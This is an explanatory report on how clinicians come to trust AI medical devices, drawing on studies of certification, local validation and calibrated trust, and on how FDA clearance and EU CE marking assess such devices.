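# How clinicians come to trust AI medical devices, and why trusting a device is not the same as taking responsibility for its use

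## What are AI medical devices, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI medical device is software or equipment that uses machine learning for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or monitoring, and that falls under medical device law. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples, such as thousands of scans that doctors have already labelled, rather than having developers write them by hand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised for sale, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most are for radiology, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list. According to The Medical Futurist, none uses generative AI, so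 the list does not include the chatbots that many people now associate with AI.

Clinicians differ over what would make them trust an AI medical device. Some accept it once a regulator has allowed it on the market, much as they accept a potassium value from the hospital laboratory without asking how the analyser works. Others want to use it for a while first and see how well it performs. Clinicians in either group may trust the device and still hesitate to take responsibility for a decision based on it.

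### Which software counts as a device

One example of an AI medical device is software that looks for bleeding in the brain. A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan, which produces a stack of X-ray cross-sections of the head. The software analyses the images within a few minutes and, if it finds signs of a bleed, flags the scan and moves it to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan, but the software changes the order in which she reads them and perhaps how carefully she looks.

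In the United Kingdom, an AI system for healthcare is a medical device if its designers meant it for purposes like diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition in its report on an expert group that the British regulator convened.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exclusion, under which software must meet four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, begins with the criterion that the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image. The software in the CT example analyses scans to flag brain bleeds, so it remains a device.

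Much other hospital software may fall outside medical device regulation. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* mentions programs that recommend orders, match a patient's details to guidelines, send reminders about preventive care or summarise patient data, though a function that supports time-critical decisions stays regulated. The radiologist may have both regulated and unregulated software on the same screen, and they may look alike. This matters for anyone whose trust rests on certification, because the reminder software may have none. Certification here means official permission to market a device, through FDA authorisation in the United States or CE marking in the European Union, each obtained by a different route.

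### Trust and reliance

A clinician trusts a device when she is willing to rely on its output without fully checking it, in a case where a mistake would matter. This is one of many definitions of trust. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, cites a survey that collected over 300 from psychology, sociology and economics. The review gives most prominence to the 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In their view, there can be confidence but not trust when nothing is at risk. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine at all, since on Annette Baier's account trust depends on the other party's goodwill (summarised by Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future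 of Medical AI*).

Reliance is what the clinician does with the output. She may follow it, check it or ignore it, however she feels about it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, separates reliance from trust and places trust in a sequence of four steps. A person's beliefs about the automation (this software catches most large bleeds) produce an attitude, which is trust. That attitude leads to an intention (I will not look twice at scans without a flag), and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Defining trust as willingness puts it a little closer to intention than Lee and See would like, because they feared that defining it as intention or behaviour would confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. Their worry is fair, but it matters little as long as we distinguish willingness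 from the act.

Trust and reliance do not always occur together. If the hospital's protocol requires the radiologist to open flagged scans first, she has to rely on the software even if she doesn't trust it after seeing it flag harmless calcium deposits all week. A colleague at a small clinic may trust the same software but seldom use it, because few of his patients need a head scan.

A heavy workload can have the same effect as a protocol. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a paper on automation in spaceflight, notes that operators under a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it. Self-confidence also affects trust and reliance. Lee and See describe a study in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced both more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, who were less confident of finding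 their own way. They also report that people are more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, even though the same people tend to say they prefer the automated aid.

A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of how clinicians use a device. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, separates what clinicians report from what they do. Clinicians reported more trust, more confidence or more willingness to adopt the system in 28 of the studies, and 11 studies documented a favourable change in what clinicians did. The review treats a lower rate of overrides as one such change. A clinician overrides a device by going against its output, so fewer overrides are an improvement only if the device was right in the cases concerned.

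### Calibrated trust, and the figures it depends on

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot and failed to take over as it flew them into a crash, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours because of a faulty navigation system before it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the device is for the task and patients at hand.

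Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A radiologist with highly specific trust might rely on the software for large fresh bleeds, give its results less weight for patients who have just had brain surgery, and reassess her trust after the hospital replaced its scanner. She could not make these adjustments if she simply trusted "the AI" as a whole.

Overtrust is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A radiologist shows this bias when she sees a faint white crescent along the skull but dismisses it because the software didn't flag it. JD Supra reports that the FDA, in its guidance, considers the danger greatest when time is short, as it normally is in an emergency department.

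To calibrate her trust, the radiologist needs to know the software's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence of bleeds. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the software flags. Specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag. Both describe the software's performance on a given set of scans. Prevalence is the share of all those scans that show a bleed, so it describes the patients rather than the software.

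Prevalence is easy to overlook, and it changes what a flag is worth. Imagine that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and that it analyses 1,000 scans from an emergency department where one scan in ten shows a bleed. Of the 100 scans with a bleed it flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 900 without one it wrongly flags another 90. Half of all flags are therefore false. Now move the same software to a clinic where only 2% of scans show a bleed, and suppose that sensitivity and specificity stay as they were:

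| Per 1,000 scans | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 2 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | about 16% |
| Bleeds among scans without a flag | 10 in 820 | 2 in 884 |

In the clinic a flag deserves much less trust than in the emergency department, while the absence of a flag deserves rather more.

The figures in this example are invented, but the same pattern appears in real evaluations. Alattal and colleagues showed their expert group three models that predicted heart attacks in 10,000 synthetic patient records. Although the simplest model had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 85%, only 46% of its positive results were correct. Together, these figures imply that roughly one record in seven belonged to a patient with a heart attack. A hospital cannot tell from a developer's headline accuracy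 how often a flag will be right on its own wards. To find out, it needs local validation, which means testing the device on its own patients and equipment before or during use.

The radiologist must account for her decision whether she follows the device's flag or overrides it. Professional responsibility is the duty to make a clinical decision with due care and to answer for it to patients and colleagues. Liability is the legal duty to compensate a patient for harm. A radiologist may have to explain a missed bleed at a departmental meeting even if no court would order her to pay anything. A hospital or manufacturer may also owe compensation for a scan that she read with due care.

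### Trust before use and trust from use

A radiologist already trusts new software to some degree when her hospital switches it on, before she has any experience of it. Lee and See explain that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation required of everyone in that role. Contracts, formal rules and legal remedies also make it easier to depend on a stranger, because they offer protection if something goes wrong. Certification, the manufacturer's reputation and a recommendation from a colleague at another hospital can also create trust before a clinician has used a device. Even a rumour had a measurable effect in an experiment that Lee and See cite. False alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, and a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the delay.

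Trust based on rules and reputations has a weakness because they describe normal cases. Lee and See warn that trust based on a category, such as "certified device", can collapse in abnormal situations because the assurances no longer apply. A radiologist who trusts the bleed software only because a regulator authorised it has little other basis for trusting it when she sees a kind of patient whom the testing may not have included.

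The other ground for trust is the device's performance, which the clinician learns about by working with it. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Early trust can rest on purpose alone, because a new user has no record of performance to consult but often has a clear statement of purpose. In one study, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust based on that purpose.

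Hoff and Bashir (2015) gave the two grounds their current names in a model that extends Lee and See's. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes the model as having three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust varies with the circumstances, and learned trust comes from what the person knows of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust into initial learned trust, which exists before any interaction with the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during it. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programmers' tools, lists experience with similar systems, brand reputation and technical knowledge among the sources of initial learned trust. *Acceptance, initial trust formation, and human biases in artificial intelligence*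 says that clinicians base their initial trust on assumptions and quick inferences from limited information, and that this trust depends on whether they expect the output to be relevant to the case at hand.

Initial trust also affects whether people develop trust based on experience. People tend not to use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do. Lee and See infer that a small difference in initial trust may lead one operator to use the automation and another to work by hand, after which their opinions of it grow further apart. When automation performs badly at first and then improves, people trust it less than its later reliability would justify. Much of this evidence comes from simplified simulations of industrial plants and vehicles, and Lee and See caution that laboratory results may not carry over to real workplaces.

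Unlike many of those systems, the bleed software lets the radiologist gather evidence about its performance before she relies on it. She can read the scan and make up her mind before checking whether the software raised a flag. With an automatic pump controller, an operator can observe it at work only by letting it control the pump.

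## Do clinicians trust a device because it has been certified?

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands about AI and ways of explaining its outputs. Three of the eight who discussed the point said that trust comes automatically with testing, certification and approval. The researchers compare this with the way clinicians trust laboratory results and equipment without knowing exactly how the machines work or when someone last calibrated them.

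The study was small and exploratory. The researchers recruited six women and five men through networking and word of mouth. The participants had between two and 30 years of experience in fields from general practice to surgery. The researchers scheduled 30 minutes for each interview. The interviewer also asked about current uses of AI, hopes and worries, and three methods of explanation, so there was only one open question about trust. The interviewer did not ask everyone every question, which is why the count is out of eight rather than 11.

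Three out of eight is a very weak basis for a general claim. If the eight had been a random sample of Dutch clinicians, the 95% confidence interval for the share who think this way would run from about 14% to 69% (Wilson's method). They were not, and Röber and colleagues warn that people interested in the subject, perhaps with strong opinions about it, were more likely to accept the invitation. The other five did not necessarily disagree, since they may not have thought of certification during a half-hour interview. All the interviewees also reported that AI decision tools played very little part in their work, so most were probably predicting how they would feel about a certified device.

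In the same short passage, Röber and colleagues report that trust grows as clinicians use a device and experience its benefits, but they do not say how many people thought so. They also mention senior clinicians' reluctance and one interviewee's unease about responsibility. They do not divide people into those who base their trust on certification and those who base it on experience, and the same person could easily do both.

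A doctor who accepts a potassium value from the laboratory relies on the regulator that allowed the analyser onto the market, on the staff who calibrate it and run control samples with known values, and on years of earlier results that made sense for her patients. A clinician who trusts a certified device "like the laboratory" could have any of these in mind. The Dutch interviewees also cared about more than certification. Five of nine called the validation of AI devices extremely important and difficult, and in about half of the interviews the clinician asked, unprompted, for background such as the training data and the method of validation.

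### Interviews in Jordan and Singapore

Clinicians in Jordan put more weight on proof from their own hospitals. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and allied health professionals at eight institutions. One interviewee, a senior cardiologist, would not fully trust a tool until it had proved itself "in our patients and in our hospital".

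Other participants gave reasons why a tool that worked elsewhere might not work in Jordan. An infectious disease specialist pointed out that bacteria in Jordan and the United States resist different antibiotics, so a tool trained on American prescribing could recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist described patients who don't mention the herbal remedies they take because they don't think of them as medicine. A tool with no prompt for herbal remedies cannot warn of interactions with them. Either tool could have performed well in every test in the country where it was built.

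A senior oncology nurse, by contrast, would trust a tool if the hospital told her it was verified and safe, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm". Both look to the hospital, but the cardiologist wants to see results, while the nurse wants an assurance from people who have seen them.

These interviews were longer than the Dutch ones, at 45 to 60 minutes, and included more people. They still show what professionals consider reasonable rather than what makes them trust a device at work. Some participants had used AI tools, while others were imagining using them. Abu Assab and colleagues also note that local validation came up partly because of the interviewers' prompts, which may have made it more prominent.

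In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) spoke to 20 of the 31 eligible doctors at a public clinic in Singapore. All 20 had used Lunit INSIGHT CXR, software the clinic had introduced to look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority had approved the software, and the clinic's parent organisation had tested and reviewed it before use. When the software marked an X-ray as normal, the doctor could act on that result before a radiologist had reported. X-rays it marked as abnormal moved up the radiologists' queue. A radiologist eventually read every X-ray.

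Several doctors trusted the programme because of the institution behind it. One found it more credible because "the whole institution has put weight behind it", and he expected the institution to have added safeguards. Many also assumed, correctly, that the programme had gone through thorough validation and regulatory review. One doctor said such a review should include tests by an independent outside body and continual audits, which is a demanding standard for approval.

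### Four meanings of "approved"

A clinician who calls a device "approved" may mean that a regulator has certified it, that the hospital endorses it, that colleagues think well of it, or that published evidence supports it. The Singaporean doctors spoke of all four, often in the same interview.

In the Singaporean interviews, the doctors mostly took certification for granted. A certificate is the same for every hospital in the country, so it cannot show how the device performs in any one of them.

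A hospital endorses a device by deciding to use it there, which may involve a local test. The team in Singapore did test its software locally, and lowered the score at which it marks an X-ray as abnormal from 0.15 to 0.10 so that it would miss fewer abnormalities. Endorsement may also make staff feel that they have no choice. One doctor said that in the local culture people do what their superiors ask without asking why. But Kuang and colleagues found that many participants took the compulsory introduction as a sign that the tool was legitimate, and not only as an order.

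Certification and endorsement often do not coincide. At the time of Röber and colleagues' study, more than 200 AI products for radiology were on the European market, but hospitals had integrated few of them into routine care. Conversely, a hospital may install reminder software that needs no certificate, and staff may trust it because the hospital chose it.

Colleagues' opinions of the software influenced doctors at the Singaporean clinic. Radiologists had taught the doctors to read chest X-rays, so a radiologist's good opinion carried special authority. The doctors also shared stories about it. One recalled hearing that the software had spotted a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make the lung collapse) and that the patient had then received care. Such stories are easy to remember but are weak evidence of reliability, because doctors can't tell them about abnormalities that everyone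 missed. Another doctor cautioned that wide use does not make a tool correct.

The remaining reason for trusting a device was evidence of its accuracy. One doctor wanted to know its sensitivity, its specificity and the reference standard used to measure them, as for any other medical test. Another felt reassured after learning at a briefing that the sensitivity was high, and concluded that an X-ray marked as normal most likely was normal.

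The doctor's conclusion was reasonable, but she could not have drawn it from the software's sensitivity alone. At the lower threshold, the software had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. In the evaluation, 91.3% of its "normal" results and 76.7% of its "abnormal" results were correct. These four figures imply that about half of the X-rays in the evaluation showed an abnormality, so the last two would differ at a clinic where abnormalities were more or less common.

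The certificate and the clinic's endorsement covered all of the software's results, but some doctors trusted its "normal" results more than its "abnormal" ones. Between May and July 2025 it marked 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) as abnormal, and these doctors felt that it raised too many false alarms. They preferred to wait for the radiologist when it reported an abnormality, but were happy to use its "normal" results to send patients home sooner.

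The study cannot show which of the four grounds produced the trust, because the doctors received a tool that was already certified, locally tested and officially endorsed, and radiologists still checked every X-ray. The doctors may also have been too polite to criticise the tool. The interviewer was a family physician in their workplace, and the colleague who ran the programme sat in on two sessions before the team decided that this might inhibit criticism.

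### Trust can vary when the certificate does not

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, most of them from intensive care units and emergency departments at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and found that trust in AI recommendations varied widely with the patient's condition. For stable patients on an ordinary ward, 75% would trust the recommendations somewhat or strongly, compared with 47% for ward patients who were getting worse and 44% for both critically ill patients in intensive care and emergency patients without a diagnosis. The difference between stable patients and each of the other groups was statistically significant. If clinicians trusted a device simply because it was certified, they should trust it about equally for all the patients its certificate covers.

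The survey is only indirect evidence about certification because it asked about AI in general, with no particular product or certificate for respondents to consider. A certificate might raise trust for all four groups of patients without changing the gaps between them. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice, and the scenarios were hypothetical.

The survey by Darla and colleagues cannot show whether clinicians care about certification, because none of the questions they report covered it. They asked respondents to rate the importance of six factors for adopting AI: little disruption to work, better patient outcomes, agreement with clinical judgement, clear recommendations, an intuitive interface and training. Between 70% and 91% of respondents rated each factor highly.

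The researchers also showed mock alerts to 11 clinicians in interviews. Nine wanted a link to the study behind the recommendation, seven with a full explanation and two with a brief message. Eight preferred the alert that did not mention AI. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order, so these preferences are only suggestive. The preference for a link fits the wish for evidence expressed by clinicians in Singapore and the Netherlands.

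### What experiments with clinicians have tested

In interviews, clinicians explain why they trust a device, but they may be wrong about the reasons. An experiment can randomly vary one piece of information and measure its effect on trust.

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a Stanford University preprint, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) studied 420 US physicians in family and internal medicine. Each physician read about a 33-year-old woman and an invented AI tool called MedAssist. In one version she had symptoms of depression, and the tool advised whether to prescribe an antidepressant. In the other she had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the tool advised whether to refer her for an assessment. The researchers also randomly gave each physician a short or long description of the tool.

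The short description had five sentences on how the hospital used the tool, how to operate it and which patient records it drew on. The long one added five sentences on where developers had built and trained the tool, its training data and its AUC. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

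The extra information made little difference. Physicians rated their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale. The long description raised agreement with "I am confident in this decision" by 0.14 points (p = 0.024), but after a correction for testing several outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.072, above the usual limit of 0.05. The long description changed agreement by −0.02 points for the statement that MedAssist had improved the physician's confidence in the decision, and by 0.04 points for the statement that it had improved the patient's care.

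The published coefficient and p-value for the first statement are consistent with a true effect of anywhere from almost zero to about 0.3 points. The trial therefore makes a large gain in confidence unlikely, at least for this kind of text, but its non-significant result does not rule out a small one.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the response was weak because physicians already face so many alerts and so much electronic information that a few more sentences have no immediate impact. The content may also have been of little help, because an AUC describes how well a tool ranks patients overall, and a physician cannot work out from it how often a particular recommendation will be right. Physicians may also have studied the details less closely for an online vignette than they would have for a real patient.

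The trial's main limitation here is that the added sentences did not cover certification. They described where the tool came from and how it performed, which is closer to published evidence than to a regulator's certificate. Physicians might respond more strongly to a short official verdict than to technical details they have to interpret, but the trial did not test this.

The type of decision did affect trust. Physicians in the prescription version scored 0.21 points lower on whether they would trust MedAssist to give consistent recommendations for all patients, and they relied more on their own examination. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation, but the result resembles the pattern at Emory, where trust fell as the patients became sicker.

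Physicians who already knew AI well or had used it in practice or research gave higher ratings than other physicians for how much MedAssist improved their confidence (by 0.27 points) and the patient's care (by 0.35 points). They did not rate the tool itself as more trustworthy. The abstract and the results table give different corrected p-values for the two improvement ratings, but all are below 0.05. The researchers could not assign earlier experience at random, so enthusiasm for AI may explain both the experience and the higher ratings.

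In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) tested a related question, whether it matters who sells the tool. In their experiment, 114 German radiologists made ten choices, each between two hypothetical tools or neither. The tools differed in provider, task, diagnostic quality, time saved and price. The provider could be a scanner maker, a supplier of software that stores images and manages reports, or an AI start-up.

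The provider had no significant effect on the choices (p = 0.14). Among the features other than price, time savings accounted for 38% of the relative importance, the task for 32%, quality for 22% and the provider for 8%. The radiologists would pay €2.46 per scan for a tool that halved diagnosis time, and €1.51 for one that found abnormalities they would have missed.

Every diagnostic tool in the final survey was at least as good as the radiologist. The researchers had first included tools that performed worse, but removed them because the experts who tested the survey always avoided them. Participants could therefore take a basic level of quality for granted, roughly as someone who trusts certified devices does. The percentages would probably have been different if some of the tools had been unreliable, so they don't show that radiologists care more about speed than about safety.

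The experiment is also more about buying than trusting. A radiologist may buy software to save time and still check all its output. Von Wedel and Hagist found no significant link between respondents' trust in AI and their preferences among the tools. Certification was not one of the five features. Respondents made their choices in 2020 and 2021, when fewer such products were on sale.

### How patients respond to approval

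Researchers have tested the effect of regulatory approval on trust directly, but with patients rather than clinicians. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for a fictional smartwatch and phone app that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause blood clots. Each patient compared 16 pairs of labels, choosing from each pair the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

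The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability that patients chose a device when one item on its label changed and the rest stayed the same.

| Change to the label | Would trust it more | Would rather use it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High instead of low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Check by a health care provider mentioned | +15.5 | +17.9 |
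| Advantage over usual care mentioned | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data shared only if the patient opts in | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Endorsement by experts mentioned | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety audits | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.7 (not significant) |

Approval had the largest effect on trust but only the fourth largest on willingness to use the device. Oversight by a health care provider had the largest effect on willingness. These effects are not fully comparable, because for accuracy the alternative was a worse figure, while for approval it was a label that did not mention approval. Some patients may have assumed from the omission that the device was not approved.

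In a second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, participants rated labels one at a time. When a label mentioned approval, the odds of a higher rating for "This label gives me all the information I need" roughly doubled. Mentioning approval had no clear effect on whether the label helped participants decide about using the device.

A larger US survey experiment in *JAMA Network Open* (2026) compared national with local approval. Its 3,000 participants, all members of the public, chose between imaginary medical visits in which AI helped to diagnose a rash. Approval by a national regulator and certification by a nationally recognised medical institution each raised the probability of choosing a visit by 11.1%, compared with no approval. Certification by a local hospital raised it by 7.8%. Performance had a much larger effect, raising the probability by 32.5% when the AI was better than a specialist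 rather than worse than a general practitioner.

The public's preference for national approval contrasts with the Jordanian cardiologist's wish for proof from the hospital's own patients. The small effect of external validation on Zhu and colleagues' patients is consistent with this contrast. However, we cannot use patients' answers to estimate how a certificate affects clinicians. A patient usually sees one result from a device and has little chance of checking it, whereas a clinician may see hundreds, learn later which were wrong and have to defend the decisions. Patients also valued oversight by a professional, so part of their trust depends on that professional having good reasons for trusting the device.

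A survey of the wider American public found similar support for regulation. In *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026) told 982 adults about an AI tool that helps doctors detect eye damage from diabetes, and 67% said it was important that the FDA had approved it. The researchers had expected people who were comfortable with the tool to care less about approval, but these people cared more. The researchers did not vary the tool's approval status, so the survey shows that people value approval but doesn't measure how much approval changes their trust.

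### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have tested clinicians' trust in a device by changing only whether it is certified. The claim that clinicians trust a device because it is certified therefore rests on what a few of them have said in interviews.

A suitable experiment could use the software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Several hundred radiologists would read the same head scans with the same software output. The researchers would tell a random half that the FDA had authorised the software, and the other half that the FDA was still reviewing it. Both groups would need to be told because radiologists who heard nothing might assume that the software was authorised, as many of the Singaporean doctors did. At the end, the researchers would ask participants what status they remembered, because the stated status could not have affected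 anyone who hadn't noticed it.

The researchers could independently vary the other grounds for trust in the same experiment. Half of the radiologists would learn that their hospital endorsed the software, half would read a colleague's recommendation, and half would see the software's sensitivity and specificity from a local test. If certification raised trust only among radiologists who had not seen the test results, they were probably using it as a substitute for information about accuracy. If it raised trust equally whether or not they had seen the results, it must have offered something else, such as legal reassurance.

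The researchers would need to record whether radiologists followed the software when it was wrong, as well as how much they said they trusted it. The software should therefore miss some bleeds and raise some false alarms. If certification made radiologists accept more correct flags and no more incorrect ones, it would have improved their decisions. If they accepted more incorrect flags too, it would also have increased automation bias.

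Such a trial would need more participants than most of the studies so far. Suppose that each radiologist made one decision, and that certification raised the share who followed the software from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 770 radiologists, 385 in each group. They could use fewer if each radiologist read many scans.

Radiologists in an experiment know that no patient will suffer from a mistake, so a test in a working hospital would also be useful. Some hospitals run software for research before a regulator authorises it. If the software, the staff instructions and the mix of patients stayed the same after authorisation, the hospital could compare how often radiologists overrode the software in the months before and after. But hospitals are likely to change the instructions when the software is authorised, which would make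 it hard to separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of the hospital's endorsement.

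## What does certification show about a device, and what does it leave open?

A certificate can justify a clinician's trust only to the extent that examiners checked what matters for her patients. What they check depends on whether the device is being certified in the United States or the European Union, how risky it is, and whether a similar device is already on sale.

### Three routes to the American market

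The FDA divides medical devices into three classes, from low risk (class I) to high risk (class III). Most AI devices are in class II and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. For this clearance, the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, known as the predicate.

A company that wants to sell software that looks for brain bleeds first names a predicate, such as a rival's program that flags bleeds on head CT scans. It then shows that both programs have the same intended use. Because the two programs use different models, the company must also show that the differences in technology raise no new questions of safety and that its program is at least as safe and effective as the rival's. If the FDA agrees, it clears the software for sale and publishes a summary of the evidence.

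The evidence for certification often consists of results on stored scans that radiologists have already labelled. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. Only 305 of their summaries said how the manufacturer had collected its study data, and in 252 of those the data were purely retrospective. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 61 orthopaedic AI devices went through an ordinary 510(k) review. For about 20% of them, the manufacturers reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to the predicate. For another 72% they reported a retrospective analysis, and for 8% a prospective trial, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the data.

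A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can ask for De Novo classification, which requires showing that the device is safe and effective in its own right. LumineticsCore, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, took this route in 2018 after a prospective study at several sites (Hekler and Buettner, 2026, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*). Premarket approval, the strictest route, applies to class III devices and requires the manufacturer to supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness before the FDA approves the sale.

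Of the 691 devices, 668 (96.7%) came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. Strictly speaking, the FDA "approves" only devices that go through premarket approval. So when a clinician calls an AI device "FDA-approved", the FDA has nearly always cleared it by comparison with another device.

The comparison is weak if nobody tested the predicate well. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. Small losses could also add up. If each of five successive programs were one percentage point less sensitive than its predicate, and reviewers considered each difference negligible, the last would be five percentage points less sensitive than the original. The FDA partly guards against this. When it grants a De Novo request, it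 sets conditions that later devices of the same type must also meet, often including performance tests.

### CE marking and notified bodies

In the European Union, no government agency decides whether an ordinary AI device may go on sale. The manufacturer works out the device's risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III) from rules in the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

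For these classes the manufacturer must hire a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical documents, though for the middle classes it may examine the documents for only a sample of devices. It also checks the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer sets out the clinical data on the device. These data need not come from a new trial and can, under certain conditions, come from studies of an equivalent device. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, and the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product. The notified body then returns for regular audits.

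A clinician cannot tell from a CE mark alone how much evidence there was for a device. Hekler and Buettner list a Google program that identifies skin lesions and had a CE mark in the lowest risk class. Its only validation came from retrospective comparisons with human readers.

The rules may soon change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would match the involvement of notified bodies more closely to risk and let manufacturers use more kinds of evidence. The Council of the European Union's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, records broad support among member states, though several were wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

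### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for manufacturers of "high-risk" systems, which generally include AI devices that need a notified body. These manufacturers must, among other things, manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. For medical devices, these duties were due to start in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 August 2028.

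Even then, many devices will be exempt. A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter for public hospitals.

The duties could also shrink. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. According to MedTech Europe, which represents the device industry, the Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements entirely into device law, but the Council's preference for two parallel sets of rules prevailed. The revision of the Medical Device Regulation has reopened the question, and several member states support limiting how far the AI Act applies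 to medical devices. For now, a CE mark on an AI device is not evidence that the manufacturer has met the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

### How many devices have evidence from patients?

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 (2.5%) to prospectively registered trials. Twelve had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for such outcomes. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial of any kind.

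Nine of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and industry sponsored 32 of the 34. Only nine trials reported results for subgroups such as women or older patients, and many excluded pregnant women. Four were retrospective, although the review describes all 34 as prospective.

The search could have missed many studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through registry numbers in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, and they could not open some of those summaries in full. A trial that a hospital ran after clearance would not appear in a summary written at the time. Devices that took the two stricter routes may also be underrepresented, because the FDA publishes different documents for them. The search did not cover manufacturers' unpublished tests or look systematically for unregistered studies. And because the reviewers classified each trial by its main outcome, a trial that counted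 deaths as a secondary outcome would not be among the three.

The review's search seems to have missed a trial that its own introduction cites. MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, used Transpara, which has FDA clearance. But the review's table lists no single-country trial from outside the United States.

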